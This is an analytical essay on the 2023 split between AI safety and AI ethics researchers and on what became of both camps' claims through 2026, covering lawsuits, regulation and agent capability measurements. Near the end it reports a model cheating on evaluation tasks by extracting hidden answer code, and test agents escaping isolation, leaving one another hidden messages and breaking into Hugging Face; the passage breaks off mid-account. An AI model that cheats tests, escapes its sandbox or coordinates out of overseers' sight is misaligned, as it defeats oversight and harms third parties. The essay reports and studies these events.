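Like Roose's report three years earlier, the article summarises the sceptics' views without naming them. It says that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". That may be true of imminent danger, but many researchers in AI Impacts' surveys thought the eventual risk was considerable.

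The two camps of 2023 still appear in the article, but most of the conflict is now between people who fear extinction and companies that want fewer rules. Merve Hickok, whose organisation promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embraced "AI safety" or pushed back against it, and that civil rights needed more attention.

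In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The announcement had more than 100 million views. According to the magazine, more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023, but the warning's reach and the political climate had changed.

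## Calls in 2023 to treat both kinds of risk together

While the press reported a feud, some researchers tried to end it. Some of them thought each group should do its own work and leave the other alone. Others wanted both groups to support the same laws, even if for different reasons. A few argued that present harms could build up into a catastrophe, and that the two groups were therefore working on parts of the same problem.

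### Dividing the work

Five years before its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2018) saw little reason for the two fields to compete. It described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It also thought the fields attracted different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study algorithmic bias than superintelligence.

When safety research was tiny, it was easier to believe that the two camps could leave each other alone. But a government that holds one summit or sets up one institute has to decide how much of it to devote to each kind of risk, and the camps leaving each other alone does not help it decide.

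Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggested making such decisions the way companies do, with a risk matrix, which charts how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. In their tentative version, extinction by a runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact. Environmental damage from data centres is also very likely, and they rate its impact as medium to low compared with industries such as construction.

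They took two principles from risk management: the response to each risk should be in proportion to it, and the responses should fit together. They compared the situation to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that the whole business depends on burning too much carbon. Competent managers would work on both problems.

A company can also respond to a risk by tolerating it, reducing it, passing it to someone else or stopping the activity that causes it. The pause letter asked companies to stop an activity for a while, but someone could agree with the extinction statement and still decide to tolerate the risk for now. The distinction is useful because people in 2023 often argued as if anyone who admitted the danger had to accept a particular remedy.

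The matrix is less useful for deciding where extinction belongs. Yudkowsky would reject "unlikely", while Bender regarded the scenario as a fantasy. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) thought this disagreement was arguably one of the root differences between the groups, and that it contributed to their disputes about money, urgency and good faith. They also thought the groups' values differed, with safety researchers mostly wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Ranking risks by their total impact therefore leans towards the safety researchers' values.

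Sætra and Danaher acknowledged that some scholars consider measuring risk a political act, because the choice of which risks to measure favours some people over others. They hoped critics would use the matrix anyway, for instance to argue that their opponents gave extinction too much weight.

### Supporting the same laws

The organisation behind the extinction statement looked for laws that both groups could accept. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list from 2023, recommends three. Two come from the AI Now Institute, the research centre that Whittaker used to lead, and one from the European Union's draft AI Act:

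- Developers of general-purpose AI should be liable for the harm it causes, and should not be able to escape with a standard disclaimer that leaves their customers responsible. The Center thought that this would help victims of misinformation and bias, and would also make companies take safety seriously from the start.
- Regulators should examine how companies build these systems, including their training data, as well as how customers use them. This could reduce bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. The Center also hoped it would help prevent systems from learning the wrong goals and slow the "dangerous pace" of progress.
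- A person should be able to step in and override a high-risk system. That person might catch a biased decision, or disable a hazardous system before it did any damage.

Algorithmic bias comes up under all three proposals. The Center had left discrimination out of the immediate risks listed in its press release for the extinction statement, so including bias here was a concession to its critics.

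Other people who feared extinction asked for similar things. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* first recommends independent audits. It also recommends liability, which Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had demanded in their reply to the pause letter. In written testimony to the US Senate in July, Russell (2023) called for rules that could adapt to increasing risks "while responding to present harms". He wanted regulators to remove a system from the market if it violated basic safety requirements.

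In October, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and more than 20 colleagues published a short paper on managing AI risks. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They combined the two because, they argued, present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. They warned of large-scale social harms as well as malicious use and loss of control. But they did not say how to divide the money between safety and ethics, and much of the dispute was about that division.

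A law that serves both purposes may serve one much better than the other. Someone can sue if a program wrongly refuses them a loan, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible before it had paid for the damage. A caseworker with enough time and authority can overrule a program that stops a person's benefits, but Hinton was worried about a system that would persuade her not to. Audits have a similar limit, because checking lending software for bias doesn't show whether a model could help someone design a virus.

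Each group would still need its own tests and experts. But lawmakers could have passed rules on liability and outside audits without first deciding who was right about extinction, which makes this the most practical of the proposals.

### Connecting the dangers

Seth Lazar had co-written the essay that denied extinction was a global priority. In July, he and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, published an editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They pointed out that companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. Lazar and Nelson feared that research priorities were being set around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions.

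They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a model that always obeys its owner is safe in a narrow technical sense, but an employer could use it to watch every worker, or a dictator to find every opponent. Its safety then depends on who owns it and who can stop them, and engineers are not especially qualified to decide that.

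In November, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford on this approach. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a conversation between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the few people who had signed both the extinction statement and the fairness conference's statement, proposed a more specific connection in a paper that first appeared in January 2024. She distinguished two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a machine much smarter than people. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society over time, until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

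AI could contribute to a national crisis without any system having goals of its own or escaping human control. For example, fake news stories and videos might leave people unable to agree on who won an election, after automation has put many of them out of work and banks and power companies have come to depend on AI software with the same hidden weakness. A country could probably cope with any one of these problems. But if criminals then used the weakness to shut down the electricity supply, a government that half the population considered illegitimate might be unable to keep order, and the crisis might spread abroad.

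On this view, someone who works on misinformation may also be working on existential risk. Ryan Calo had made a similar point in May about inequality and unreliable information. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recommends building on this earlier work, which places today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on "a common continuum" of unequal power and lost human agency.

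Harms could plausibly combine in this way, but it's hard to say how likely a collapse is. Societies also repair damage, and one that collapses may recover, so accumulated harms may not do permanent damage. The argument also doesn't make the decisive risk any smaller. Someone who expects a sudden takeover still needs a way to prevent it, and reducing misinformation would not provide one.

It is also risky to defend work on present harms by saying that they might lead to disaster. If a scoring system keeps refusing an older woman housing, she deserves help even if her case has no effect on the survival of civilisation.

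### Harris's speech and the summit letter

Politicians tried to bring the two sides together that autumn, when the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October, two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations complained to Rishi Sunak in a letter. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) lists human rights groups, trade union bodies and academics among the signatories. They said the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", while a few companies tried to shape the rules. In a passage published by UNI Global Union, they called the summit "a closed-door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems.

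The signatories objected to who was invited to the summit as much as to its subject. Even with a much broader agenda, the summit could have excluded the people they represented.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could endanger humanity's existence, and she called for global action. But she added that other threats also felt existential to many people. Her examples were an old man removed from his health plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs, and the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that a flood of disinformation was an existential threat to democracy.

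Harris, the US vice president, was using the word as Whittaker had in May. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. She also said that voluntary promises by companies were only a first step, because without strong oversight some companies would put profit before their customers' wellbeing.

However, both of her examples of threats to humanity involved people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention a machine that nobody can control, which worried Hinton and Yudkowsky most. Her definition of safety was broad enough to include that danger, but in the speech she mainly reconciled present harms with future misuse.

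### Why people refused

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, objected to Harris's offer two weeks later. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), he agreed that AI should be safe and thought her speech was smart politics, but he urged people who care about AI's present harms to resist "the broad political banner".

His reason came from American history. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promoted racial equality as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Chen cited the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers ended up asking whether the police followed fair procedures, and the government modernized the police and eventually built more prisons. Chen feared that activists would likewise spend their time enforcing audits and reports, and be unable to challenge the constant surveillance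 and the loss of workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable.

This is a serious objection to shared laws, since both groups wanted audits. But Chen's article offers no alternative, and much of what the critics of the pause letter had asked for, such as documentation and disclosure, was just as administrative. An audit can also give activists the evidence they need to demand something more radical.

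Bender's refusal was more basic, because she saw no reason for the two groups to come together. She had already objected to calling the dispute a "schism". Sætra and Danaher quote her as saying that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on real, short-term risks. She called them powerful "johnny-come-latelys" who ignored years of work by AI's critics and used "ridiculous distraction tactics".

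The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson suspected that the extinction statement was an attempt to slow down or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Gebru and Torres traced the concern with extinction to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher recognised that people who believe these things have little reason to fill in a risk matrix with the other side. They saw perhaps a slim chance that the two sides could agree on a few measures, such as audits and bans on military uses of AI.

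"Johnny-come-lately" fairly describes Hinton, who had dismissed the danger until 2023, but not Yudkowsky, who was writing about it in 2008. People can also support the same bill without being natural allies.

On the other side, people who feared catastrophe worried that a merger would bury their concern. Bristow and his co-authors report the complaint that dealing only with algorithmic harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Safety researchers also resented critics who called their concern a "fetish" or "pseudo-religious" instead of answering their arguments. (Ethics researchers, for their part, complained of being told that they only cared about political "pet issues".)

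In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* also raised a tactical objection. It warned that if "safety" came to include questions such as which ethnicities an image generator shows, conservatives might associate the term with "woke AI". A commentator who feared extinction later claimed that this had happened, though even that would not show that bias is harmless.

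### Whether the groups came closer

Some critics have since given more weight to the other side's concerns. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025) that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, took both current and long-term risks seriously. They still objected to building policy around extreme ideas such as superintelligence.

Research papers show much less contact. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two papers, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They could link 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were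 assigned at random.

That gap is real but not enormous. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was 52.9% when field labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the dispute. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

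Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to judge how the 3,536 with available text treated the other field.

| How the paper treats the other field | All papers | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it or barely engages with it | 95.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Covers its concerns without discussing its positions | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
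| Discusses its positions and connects the two | 1.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Discusses its positions mainly to reject them | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, which fits the tone of 2023, but open hostility is rare in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest category "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. That description seems too harsh for many of these papers, since someone who studies how to protect a model from hackers may have no reason to discuss racial bias. Most researchers seem to have divided the work without negotiating it.

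The exact percentages are uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 of the model's judgements, they at first agreed with it only moderately. They agreed more after reading the model's reasons, which may have swayed them.

The papers that connect the fields are often about whose values an AI system should follow, a question that neither engineers nor philosophers can answer alone. None of the 59 papers in that category deals with making models robust against attacks.

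Each of these figures combines several years, so none shows whether the gap has narrowed since 2023. The researchers can meet at the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Bo and colleagues recruited many of the 93 researchers for their 2026 survey. Even in this group, which one would expect to be unusually open to other fields, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did.

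Experts may agree about the risks more than their collaborations suggest. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated how likely 24 risks were to have catastrophic outcomes if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. The estimates for five risks exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. "Catastrophic" need not mean extinction, and these figures are no more reliable than other guesses about rare events. But Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had accused the pause letter of neglecting two of these subjects, inequality and the centralisation of power.

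## 2024 to 2026: what became of the claims about present harms

AI ethics researchers argued in 2023 that they were describing harm people could already see, so their claims should be easier to check than predictions of extinction. They named data taken without consent, exploited labour, synthetic media, discrimination, wrongful arrests and concentrated power. Much of the best evidence since then comes from lawsuits, which force companies and police forces to answer specific accusations. But few of these suits have reached trial, so many of the details still come from only one side.

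### Data taken without consent

DAIR wrote of "massive data theft" in March 2023, and Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that companies had "stolen" work from artists and authors. "Theft" can mean that a company downloaded pirated copies or trained a model on work without asking, and US courts have treated the two very differently.

Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by saving more than seven million pirated books in a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic faced a trial and possible damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, and agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, puts the payment at about $3,000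 a book for almost 500,000 books, before legal fees. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, and Anthropic says that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered have claimed their share.

Whether a company may train on work without permission depends on "fair use", a rule in American law that allows some copying for purposes such as research or criticism. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists these decisions:

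| Case | Date | What the company trained | Decision on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 23 June 2025 | Claude, on books | Fair use |
| Kadrey v. Meta | 25 June 2025 | Llama, on books | Fair use, on the evidence these 13 authors gave |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | A legal search tool, on 2,243 summaries of points of law | Not fair use |

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had no meaningful evidence that Llama would flood the market for their books. But he added that copying books without permission to train AI models will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay to use them.

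The ROSS decision is the only one of the three by an appeals court, but it is not about chatbots. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the tool only returned existing passages from court opinions, and that the judges distinguished it from systems that generate new text. ROSS also wanted to replace the service whose summaries it had copied. The decision could still help authors, because the judges counted damage to a developing market for licensing training data as a harm. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) predicts that lawyers will cite this reasoning in other AI cases.

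"Theft" is a fair word for what Anthropic did with pirate libraries. Calling all training theft is a moral claim that American law has not accepted so far, and both chatbot rulings went against it. That could change, since OpenAI's case in New York is still pending and music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion. But the critics' complaint was partly about consent, and a ruling that training is lawful does not mean that authors were asked for permission.

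### Exploited labour

The people who labelled and filtered disturbing material for AI companies soon began making the complaint about labour themselves. TIME reported in May 2023 that more than 150 people who had done such work for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok had met in Nairobi and voted to form a union.

Former Facebook moderators had also sued Meta in Kenya. Meta argued that it could not be sued there because it had no office in the country, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. That December, the Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. In the United States, people who had written and rated text for the data-labelling company Scale AI sued it over their pay and psychological harm.

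The diagnoses are strong evidence that the work can injure people, though the workers' lawyers submitted them and most of these moderators had filtered social media posts, not a chatbot's output. The Kenyan ruling decided where Meta could be sued but not whether the company had done anything wrong. The harm seems to have been real, and the critics seem to have described it accurately. It is much less clear how common such harm is among people who label data for AI companies, because contractors do most of the hiring and few publish anything about working conditions.

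### Sexual images

In 2023, Bender and Hanna listed deepfake pornography among the dangers of AI products already on the market. They were right, and the problem has since grown. "Nudifier" websites now let anyone turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most visited sites had 6.3 million visits from the European Union in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide.

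Before the EU banned sexualised deepfakes, no single EU law specifically prohibited them, Euronews (2026) reported in May. Officials mainly treated the images as a problem of content and privacy. Then Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* describes the ban as a response to the outrage that followed.

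Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that create child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

That morning, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten biggest sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. Their main precaution was a box for users to tick to confirm consent. Indicator, the publication he writes for, tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

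The test suggests that the tick box is the only safeguard, but it does not prove that any site broke the law, because an invented person cannot refuse consent. Mantzarlis thinks regulators will need to see how the sites process pictures, or be allowed to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed a regulator to do this 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services, which may work faster than pursuing each website. It is far too early to call the ban a failure, but it came more than three years after the warnings.

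### Election falsehoods

The pause letter and its critics also warned that synthetic media would flood the public with falsehoods. Elections were an obvious target, and some real cases occurred in 2024. In January, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary.

The predicted flood of AI-generated election misinformation did not come in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 political uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive; some candidates, for example, used AI to speak to voters in another language. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta announced in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated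 in that year's major elections.

Both sources had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in March 2023 that propaganda would not be the main problem, and Meta had reason to play down any propaganda spread on its platforms. Lists of known fakes also leave out fakes that nobody detected. Even so, a flood of fakes would be hard to overlook, and people on both sides of the dispute overstated the danger of one in 2024. The 2024 record is weak evidence about later elections with better tools.

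### Wrongful arrests

In several American cases, police have arrested the wrong person after a face recognition program matched that person's photograph with a suspect's. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. In her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she says she had never been to North Dakota. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

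Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo's lawyers deny that the detective relied on the match alone. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they admit the city's police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it.

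In Reno, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him with someone the casino had banned. A former guard has sworn that up to half of the system's alerts on his shifts were false, while the casino's security director put the share at about 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

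Gebru and Buolamwini's research examined how often programs make mistakes with darker faces, and the Americans known to have been misidentified are mainly Black. The recent cases suggest that a more accurate program would not be enough, because somebody also has to check the result. Officers seem to think this check is unnecessary when the score is close to 100%.

Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, though he later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his wrongful-arrest suit go ahead and refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

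Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests from facial recognition matches. That is a small number for a country of more than 300 million people, but the true number is probably higher, since a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes. The critics were right that these arrests happen and that they can ruin someone's life. We can't say how often they happen without knowing how many searches police run.

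### The Workday case

Discrimination by hiring software is harder to prove, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to sort applicants. He recalls in Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* that he began to suspect the process was automated when a rejection arrived at about that time on a weekend. He sued Workday in February 2023, a month before the pause letter.

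Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent". On 22 June 2026 she let most of an expanded suit proceed. The suit claims that Workday's software uses "proxy indicators", such as employment gaps, which can count against people who have been ill, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Workday told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that the claims are false, that its tools look only at qualifications, and that its customers make the decisions.

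No court has found that the software discriminates. The odd hour of a rejection shows that it was automatic, but not that it was unfair. Still, the rulings already matter for the critics' 2023 demand that builders answer for what their products do. If Mobley wins, a software company will not be able to leave all the responsibility with its customers.

### Concentrated power

The claim that power was becoming concentrated was true in 2023 and has become more obvious. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to spend much of that money on their investors' computing services. Synergy Research Group estimates that the three investors had more than 60% of the world market for rented computing power later that year.

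This can affect people who never use a chatbot, such as job applicants. According to court filings cited by Black Enterprise, more than 80% of American employers use AI to recruit or screen applicants. If many of them buy the same product, one flaw in it can shut a person out of hundreds of jobs, far more than a single prejudiced manager could.

DAIR also claimed that concentrated power makes society less equal. The claim is plausible, but wages and wealth depend on so many other things that no one can yet judge whether it is true.

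### Chatbots and self-harm

Neither side in the dispute said much about suicides linked to chatbots, which have been one of the most serious harms since 2023. In the week the pause letter appeared, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

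These suits do not establish how often chatbots make things worse. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else, and it may help some of them. But the number of people involved is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time.

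AI ethics researchers can claim some credit for foresight. Weizenbaum had worried since the 1960s about how readily people confided in ELIZA. In 2023 DAIR warned that human-like language "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text, though it did not predict that teenagers would treat a chatbot as their closest friend. Some signatories of the pause letter came closer to predicting this when they told two MIT students that users were growing attached to chatbots.

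### Disclosure, labelling and liability

The critics' demand for labels has become law in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots there have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has generally had to label it. Generated content also needs a mark that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies with older systems had until 2 December to add the marks.

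The ethics researchers got about half of what they wanted on disclosure. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They give other technical documentation only to regulators or businesses that build on the models, so the public does not learn how a model is designed. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026.

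The rules on discrimination have fared worse. The EU has postponed its requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the change through the European Parliament, says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the change created legal certainty and preserved the structure of the law. A European in Mobley's position will have to wait another 16 months for the requirements to apply. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

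The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm done by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A broader directive on defective products, including software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for discrimination. California has gone further on companion chatbots. Since January 2026, the state has required their operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue.

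Americans have so far got more from older laws on copyright, civil rights and false arrest than from any law written for AI. Authors received $1.5 billion under a copyright statute from 1976, and Mobley's suit relies partly on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But to sue, victims must know what happened to them and be able to wait years for an answer, as Mobley has since February 2023.

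## 2024 to 2026: what became of the claims about advanced AI

People who sued over present harms could show a court a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application, but in 2023 no AI system was known to have escaped its operators' control. DAIR called such machines imagined, and Bender and Hanna called the idea a fantasy. Lazar and colleagues thought runaway AI would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. Hinton thought machines might overtake people within 5 to 20 years, and expected AI systems to start seeking control.

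AI companies have since built agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing whatever fails. Agents act on computers instead of only producing text, so their behaviour is better evidence about these claims than anything available in 2023.

### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, times skilled programmers on a set of tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same ones. It fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish them several times faster.

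GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and got mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. GPT-4, released just before the pause letter, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 320 minutes. METR later corrected a mistake that had raised recent figures by up to a quarter, but the increase is still around 70-fold. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, warning that its tasks could not reliably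 measure horizons above 16 hours.

The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its estimates for long tasks are also uncertain, because only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times in January.

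When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete internally 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. He had little data from Anthropic, but his comparison is a good reason not to use METR's graph to predict when AI will become superhuman.

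METR has tried to fill the gap with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results.

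### AI that helps to build AI

If AI agents sped up AI research, the extinction warnings would become more urgent, because each new system could help build the next. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

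Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. It also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Bender and Hanna's 2023 complaint about company secrecy therefore applies here, although METR, unlike OpenAI or Microsoft, does not sell AI models.

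The assessment alarmed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. The speed-up might be 1.3 times or 3 times, which is too uncertain to support so precise a date. But the result surprised people who were already worried about self-improving AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

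The assessment is further evidence against Brookings' view that agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Agents still depend on people to direct the research, but their help seems very valuable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company that Margaret Mitchell had joined. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

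OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But since May, agents in training had been finding ways to get online and leave one another messages. On 4 July their activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July agents had created a new message board.

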